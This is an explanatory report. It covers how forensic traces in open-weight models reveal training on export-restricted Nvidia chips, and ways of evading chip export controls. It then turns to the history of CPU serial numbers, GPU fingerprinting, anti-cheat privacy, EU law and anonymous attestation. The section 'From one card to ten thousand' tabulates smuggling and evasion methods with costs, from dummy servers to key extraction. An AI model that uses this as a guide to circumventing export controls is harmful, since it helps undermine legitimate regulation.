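Four days before BIS announced the rule, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. DePue leads a small nonprofit called Unemployment Labs. He analyzed six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all with weights that anyone can download.

Before training starts, software fills a model with numbers that look random but come from a fixed recipe and a starting value, the seed. The GPU divides this job among many parallel workers. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on a chip with a different number of workers.

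The number of workers depends on how many processing blocks the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 blocks, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Each block runs 2,048 workers for a large job, so a B300 uses 303,104 workers and a Hopper chip uses 270,336.

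Training changes most of a model's starting numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers. When he ran the recovered settings on real chips, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An older H100 reproduced none of them, though it did reproduce numbers from an earlier DeepSeek model. Changing the seed by one broke the match.

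A coincidence on that scale is hard to believe. The remaining alternative is AMD's MI300X, which is also restricted and can produce the same layout with about half of its processing units switched off. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models.

The match identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, so the developer could in principle have trained the model on a different one. But it would be odd to use a scarce Blackwell chip for only the first few minutes, so the developer probably did at least some of the training on Blackwell. DePue also estimated how many GPUs each developer had used, but isn't confident in those figures.

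The analysis can't show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. A model trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai would contain the same traces as one trained on rented chips in Malaysia. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, citing US intelligence, had already said Moonshot used banned chips. But Fernholz also notes that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre.

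The method identifies a group of chip models, not an individual chip. Every B200 and B300 has 148 blocks, so Nvidia can't use the traces to find a particular chip's serial number or add that chip to a denylist. The traces are also available only when a developer publishes a model's weights, and developers who know about the method can probably avoid leaving them in future.

### From one card to ten thousand

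The table lists the evasions roughly from cheapest to most expensive per card, assuming a chip costs $30,000, a server holds eight chips, and a replica server costs $2,000.

| Evasion | Extra cost for one card | Extra cost for 10,000 cards | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting, or staying offline | Almost nothing | Some staff time | Somebody follows up on missing reports |
| Renting abroad | Nothing beyond the rent | Nothing beyond the rent, if the data centre will supply them | The November 2026 rule |
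| Dummy servers | $2,000 | $2.5 million | An inspector switches one on |
| Buying through intermediaries | $8,000 to $32,000 | $80 million to $320 million | A supplier notices the order |
| Extracting keys for decoys | Perhaps millions | Laboratory work on every card | Time and skill |

Leaving monitoring software off the cards is the easiest evasion method to scale, because doing so for 10,000 cards is hardly more difficult than for one. But it doesn't help anyone obtain the chips. A smuggler still has to buy the hardware and may have to get it past an inspector, so the costs grow with the number of chips.

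Renting avoids all of that, and before November it scaled almost as well. The new rule doesn't affect someone who wants one card. A company that wants 10,000 H100s in one place needs about 13 times the limit, so it must find a data centre that has a licence or is willing to break the rule.

Intermediaries can supply a few cards fairly easily, but large orders attract attention. Epoch AI mentions a broker whose $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, was big enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia. Someone diverting 10,000 cards might also need dummy servers, which someone carrying one card in a suitcase never would. Every extra broker, warehouse worker and false document increases the risk of getting caught.

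Key extraction is the only one of these evasion methods that requires a well-equipped laboratory. Smugglers have little reason to attempt it as long as they can evade the restrictions easily by unplugging the network cable.

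## What do identifiers and telemetry reveal, and can a ban work without them?

In January 1999, Intel announced that every Pentium III, its next processor for PCs, would have a unique serial number that software could read. *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999) quoted an Intel FAQ that described the number as identifying the processor "and, by association, its system". According to the InformationWeek columnist Langa, the number was 96 bits long, which allowed more serial numbers than Intel would ever need.

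Intel said the number would make online shopping more secure and help companies keep track of their PCs. Privacy groups thought it would help websites track people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International organised a boycott of Intel, according to The Newtown Bee, and a state legislator in Arizona planned a bill to ban sales of the chip there. ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* compared the number to a Social Security number. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology was complaining to the Federal Trade Commission.

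The Newtown Bee reported that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its processors. But Intel made about 85% of the world's computer processors, according to *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*, so its serial numbers would have reached most computer users.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated. The ACLU's page described a PC that would send out its number automatically whenever it was online. A PC manual, ManualsLib's *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, said that a website could read the number only if the user downloaded a program to do it. That seems right, though a shop could have refused to serve anyone who declined the program.

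Intel offered a way to turn the number off, but the number came back on every time the PC restarted. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported on 25 January, within days of the announcement, that Intel would change the design. Intel eventually agreed to work with PC makers to turn the number off before they sold the machines, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000).

Intel then left the number out of its next chip. A Wired report from April 2000, reposted on the mailing list Politech (2000), quoted an anonymous Intel source who said the benefits didn't make up for "the bad rep it would give us". A week later, Intel told The Register (2000) that the decision had nothing to do with privacy. The Register blamed both worried customers and software companies that had shown little interest. Both explanations are probably partly true, since so few programs used the number that keeping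 it wasn't worth the risk of a boycott.

### One number, many records

Suppose someone buys medicine online under their own name, argues about politics under a false one and plays a game under a third. If all three sites record the same serial number, anyone who obtains their records can link the three names. In *The Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number*, Gladman (1999) worried most about countries where a pseudonym protects people from persecution.

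A person can delete a cookie (a small file through which a website recognises a browser) or open a new email account, but they have to replace a processor to get rid of its serial number. A hardware ban depends on that difficulty, so a publisher can't make an identifier harder for cheaters to get rid of without also making it harder for everyone else.

A graphics card's UUID creates the same privacy problem as the Pentium III's serial number, but it seems to have caused far less protest, perhaps because few people know it exists.

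### Timing a GPU from a web page

Browsers don't give web pages the UUID. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed that a page could sometimes recognise a GPU without it. They used WebGL, which lets web pages draw 3D graphics, to measure tiny speed differences between a GPU's execution units, the small processors that share the work.

The web page asks the GPU to draw several points at once, with a long calculation attached to one of them. The other points take almost no time. The graphics software tends to send the same point to the same unit of the GPU each time, so the total drawing time depends mostly on how fast that unit is. The page then repeats the measurement with the long calculation on other points, and the list of times is the fingerprint. In the version for ordinary users, the page tried all 1,024 combinations of ten points, which took about 1.6 seconds in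 the background.

The researchers tested 88 devices of nine types in the laboratory. Among ten identical PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, their classifier picked the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 older PCs with Intel graphics, it was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. To check that they were measuring the chip, they swapped the processors of two PCs with built-in graphics, and the fingerprints moved with the processors.

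They then ran the first large test of the idea, collecting about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. The results were much weaker. With one earlier collection from each device to compare against, the classifier found the right device only 5.4% of the time, which is about a hundred times better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a ban.

The fingerprint was more useful when combined with other data. Trackers already record details such as a browser's version, fonts and screen size, but these change, and after an update one device can look like another. GPU timing can help tell them apart. For someone who visits a site once a week, adding it raised the median time a tracker could follow them from 17.5 to 28 days.

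An advertiser can tolerate many mistakes because confusing two people costs it a fraction of a cent, but a publisher that confuses them bans the wrong person. DrawnApart's accuracy also fell after ordinary events. Restarting the PCs cut it from 93% to 50.3% for one type of PC, and one Chrome update cut it from about 90% to about 60%.

### Faster, but not steadier

WebGPU, a newer interface, lets web pages run general calculations on a GPU as well as draw with it. Laor and colleagues expected this to make fingerprinting easier. Their prototype, which used a similar interface, told ten PCs apart with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds.

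In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used WebGPU and far more devices to test the method that Tee and Happel later adapted. The method recognised a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy, and accuracy stayed stable under various conditions in a test with over two million fingerprints. That accuracy is very good for tracking, but a publisher using the method to identify 500 players would get about 150 of them wrong.

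*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports on 1,095 records collected from volunteers' browsers, each with a different WebGPU signature. Ordinary browser details already separated 1,091 of them. When 80 of the browsers came back, only 57 produced the same WebGPU signature as before, so a ban that required an exact match would have missed the other 23.

The timings caused both results. The GPU's outputs alone sorted the 1,095 records into only 16 groups. Adding the timings made every record unique, partly because timings vary from one visit to the next even on the same machine.

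Santos-Grueiro also found that a page can learn more about a GPU than its identity. On an Apple laptop, a page could usually tell whether another program was using the GPU. On a Windows PC, a page could often tell whether the browser had already prepared a particular GPU program, even under a different user profile, which might reveal what somebody had done earlier. These were controlled experiments with artificial workloads, so they don't show that a page could identify a real program.

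Popular websites don't seem to be timing GPUs yet. Santos-Grueiro's crawler loaded 7,477 of the 10,000 most popular sites and found signs of WebGPU on 56. None ran GPU work while the page loaded, and most only requested information about the GPU or contained unused code. The crawler didn't log in or click on anything, so it could have missed some GPU work.

### What browsers have changed

Browser makers have mostly hidden or disguised the hardware details that pages can request directly. From version 1.93, Brave gives every website the same generic name for the graphics card, leaves WebGPU's hardware description empty, and randomises the list of graphics features so that two sites see different lists. Brave turned these protections on by default after a small crawl found that most of the top sites using these graphics interfaces did so only to fingerprint visitors (Sahib, *Brave improves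 protections against GPU fingerprinting*).

Firefox 145 added protections against fingerprinting in November 2025, at first only in private browsing and the strict privacy setting. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* says they cut the share of users who look unique by almost half. Gülen (2025), in *Firefox 145 launches with next-gen anti-fingerprinting protections*, reports a drop from 35% to 20%. Apple has offered fingerprinting protection in Safari's private mode since version 17 and turned it on for all browsing with iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *With iOS 26, Safari will counter one of the web’s most invasive*.

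Identifying a GPU by its timing is harder to prevent. A browser could assign work to GPU units at random, give pages a less precise clock or let each page use only one unit, though restricting pages to one unit would ruin performance. At the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, the group behind WebGPU and a privacy reviewer from Brave discussed asking users for permission or limiting WebGPU to a site's main page. Doty (2024) summarised the discussion and saw little prospect of further agreement. The WebGPU group had concluded that any real access to a GPU reveals something about it, and had already rejected the limits.

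None of this affects a program that somebody has installed. Anti-cheat software can ask the driver for the UUID directly, whatever the browser hides.

### Software that can read everything

The privacy objection to anti-cheat software is mostly about what it can access, since software running in the Windows kernel can read even a password manager or a private chat. Dorner and Klausner, whose work Alangari and Alharbi describe, evaluated four anti-cheat systems and found that two, FACEIT and Riot's Vanguard, had properties of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in an operating system. Both started when the PC did, protected themselves aggressively and scanned other programs and drivers.

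Anti-cheat software can have access to everything without sending it to the publisher, and the review cites no evidence that either company reads players' messages, but a player can't easily check. Alangari and Alharbi also summarise a legal analysis by Greidanus, which found that most games' privacy policies described anti-cheat vaguely, with phrases like "monitor RAM". These policies didn't mention that the software ran in the kernel, scanned other programs or might take screenshots.

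Players also have to trust that the software is secure. In 2022, the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver from Genshin Impact to shut down antivirus programs before installing ransomware. The attack worked even on computers without the game, because the attackers installed the driver themselves and Windows accepted its signature.

How invasive anti-cheat software is can depend as much on what it examines as on how deeply it runs in the operating system. Alangari and Alharbi reproduce Lehtonen's ratings of anti-cheat methods, which run from 1 (most invasive) to 4 (least invasive). Kernel drivers scored 2, while searching a PC for known cheat programs scored 1. All the methods that run on the publisher's server scored 4, but a server can't detect a cheat that only changes what appears on the player's screen.

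Start-up checks sent to a company's server raise a narrower objection. The TPM's report covers only how the PC started, so it contains no documents or messages, but it can reveal an unusual motherboard or a Linux installation. The TPM also has a permanent key. Usually another company checks that key and issues a temporary one for signing reports. The game publisher then doesn't need to see the permanent key, but the company that checks it can recognise the PC every time.

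Many players will accept this to get rid of cheaters. Perhaps the more serious worry is that other companies will want the same report. A bank or a video service could use it to refuse customers whose computers are safe but not set up the way the company prefers.

### What a data centre's readings reveal

Fleet telemetry reveals more about businesses than about people. Rahman and Tajdari used readings much like those that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects to distinguish training from other work. Someone with a year of a cloud company's readings could work out when it trained large models, how often its chips failed and how much of its capacity sat unused.

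Suppose the company has 10,000 GPUs and rents them out at $2 an hour. If the share in use falls from 85% to 60%, it loses about $120,000 a day in revenue. Its chip supplier could notice the drop before the company's lenders did, and would know how badly the company needed a discount on its next order, or whether it could afford the order at all.

A chip maker could also use telemetry to enforce its own prices. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI models, against Nvidia's terms, and that monitoring could help a company keep each product to its intended market. They present this as a reason for chip makers to support such mechanisms, but it also gives customers a reason to be suspicious of the mechanisms. The researchers also warn that governments could use badly designed mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate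 work, and they want rules about who may see the information and act on it.

There is no evidence that Nvidia has used Fleet Intelligence in this way. Still, a check for smuggling needs only a chip's signed identity and how long the chip took to reply. The temperature and workload readings help with maintenance, and a customer could keep those readings on its own servers.

### European law

In the European Union, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers a company's reading of an identifier from somebody's device. If the identifier is personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what the company does with it afterward.

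Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, requires a company to get a user's informed consent before storing information on the user's device or accessing information already there. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal.

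The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, interprets Article 5(3) broadly. Its Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024, treat information as "stored" even if the hardware manufacturer put it there or a program produced it by running on the device. Sending a device instructions that make it report back counts as gaining access. On this reading, the article covers a game that sends a card's UUID to a server and a web page that fingerprints a GPU by timing it, even though the fingerprint doesn't exist until the page measures it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could take a narrower view.

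Whether a device identifier is personal data depends on who has it. In a 2023 case between parts dealers and the truck maker Scania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it to a person. A game publisher that stores a UUID next to a player's email address clearly has those means. The serial number of a server that Gigabyte sold to a company usually doesn't identify a person, and the GDPR doesn't protect companies, so a cloud company that wants to keep its workload readings private has to rely mainly on its contract.

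The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless the person's own interests outweigh it, and lists preventing fraud and securing networks as examples. A publisher could probably justify a denylist this way. But the publisher first has to read the identifier, and Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no exception for legitimate interests.

Consent is a poor basis for a ban, because a cheater can refuse it. The publisher could require consent to play, but then regulators may not accept that players consented freely. A better argument is that players have asked for a fair match, and that the publisher can't provide one without recognising banned machines. EU regulators accepted a similar argument in 2012 for cookies that protect a service the user has requested, for example by detecting repeated failed logins.

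It is unclear which kinds of access this argument covers. Alangari and Alharbi report that Greidanus thinks scanning other programs or taking screenshots generally goes beyond what is strictly necessary and needs consent. Reading a few identifiers at login seems much easier to defend. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on anti-cheat software. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for access necessary for the security of a service the user has requested. That would help publishers, but they could still face lawsuits over what was necessary.

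The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and not to keep it longer than they need. Since a banned processor may change hands, a publisher would find a four-month ban easier to justify than a permanent one.

### Banning a device without identifying it

To enforce a denylist, a publisher only needs to know whether a device is on it. In ordinary attestation, each device has its own public key, so every signature identifies the device that made it. In 2004, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a method for TPMs in which a large group of devices shares one public key. Each device has a different secret, but a signature shows only that some member of the group made it.

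Anonymity makes it harder to ban anyone. Intel's anonymous signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Li described in 2007, addresses this with several revocation lists. One contains secrets that attackers have extracted from devices, so verifiers can reject signatures made with them. Another covers entire groups of devices. The most useful list for bans contains signatures from devices that have misbehaved. A verifier can add a signature to this list without knowing which device made it. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys.

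Here is roughly how the signature list works for a graphics card, using small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

At the factory, the card gets a secret number, f, and the manufacturer certifies it without seeing it. Say f is 3. When the card connects to a game, it chooses a random number B and calculates

K = B<sup>f</sup>

If B is 4, then 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so K is 18. The card sends the pair (4, 18) with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the server that the manufacturer certified the secret behind this pair but reveals neither the secret nor the certificate. The proof also includes a fresh nonce from the server.

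The publisher catches the player cheating in that session and puts (4, 18) on its list. The next day, the card chooses 9 instead and sends (9, 16). The publisher can't tell that this pair came from the same card. But the card must also prove that its secret did not produce any pair on the list. For each listed pair (B<sub>i</sub>, K<sub>i</sub>), it chooses a random r and sends

T = (B<sub>i</sub><sup>f</sup> / K<sub>i</sub>)<sup>r</sup>

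The banned card gets 4<sup>3</sup> = 18, and 18 divided by 18 is 1. Raising 1 to any power still gives 1, so the server refuses the card. A card that isn't banned, with the secret 7, gets 4<sup>7</sup>, which leaves 8. In this arithmetic 8 divided by 18 is 3, because 3 × 18 leaves 8. If r is 5, the card sends 3<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 13, and the server accepts the card. Another zero-knowledge proof shows that the card calculated T correctly, using the same secret as in its new pair.

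The publisher learns that the card is genuine and isn't on the list, but not which card it is or whether it has connected before. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers about 77 digits long.

However, the card needs a separate proof for every entry on the list, so each login takes more time and data as the list grows. Suppose each proof takes a millisecond and 160 bytes. A list of 1,000 entries would add a second and 160 kilobytes to each login. A list of a million, about the number of accounts Blizzard has banned from Overwatch 2, would add nearly 17 minutes and 160 megabytes. Letting bans expire would help a great deal by keeping the list shorter.

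In 2007, Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith proposed a similar system, called blacklistable anonymous credentials, for websites such as Wikipedia that want to block vandals without identifying them. It also needs more computation as the list grows. The following year, they published a version called PEREA, in which the user proves only that none of their last few sessions is on the list. This is much faster with a long list, but the website has to catch the vandal before the session drops out of the proof. If the proof covers 30 sessions, someone who logs in three times a day escapes the ban after ten days, so PEREA would work very badly for a publisher that bans cheaters in waves.

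A simpler compromise gives each publisher its own fixed B. If one publisher uses 4 and another uses 9, the card with secret 3 always appears as 18 to the first and 16 to the second. Each publisher only has to look up one number in its list, however long the list is, and the two can't match their records. Each can still recognise the card on every visit, but a game publisher usually knows the player's account anyway. This is probably the best of these designs for games, and it would also have answered much of the criticism of the Pentium III number.

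### What anonymity can't fix

These methods tie a ban to a secret in a chip, so a cheater who buys or borrows another device can get back in, as with any hardware ban. Anyone who buys the banned chip second-hand inherits the ban, and may find it harder to appeal because the publisher can't look up the chip's history.

They also require hardware that can store a secret securely. A TPM can do this, but GeForce cards generally don't offer games anything similar. Someone who extracts a secret can copy it to thousands of PCs. The publisher would notice thousands of players sharing one number if B were fixed, but if B were random, every copy would look like a different genuine card until somebody discovered the secret or the publisher banned a signature made with it.

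An anonymous proof does little to hide a player's identity if the login also includes an account name, payment card details and a home IP address.

Anonymity mostly hinders export controls. A data centre could use an anonymous proof to show that its chips aren't on a list of stolen ones, if the manufacturer had saved a signature from each chip before selling it. But a regulator tracing how a particular server got from Malaysia to Shanghai needs to know which server it is.
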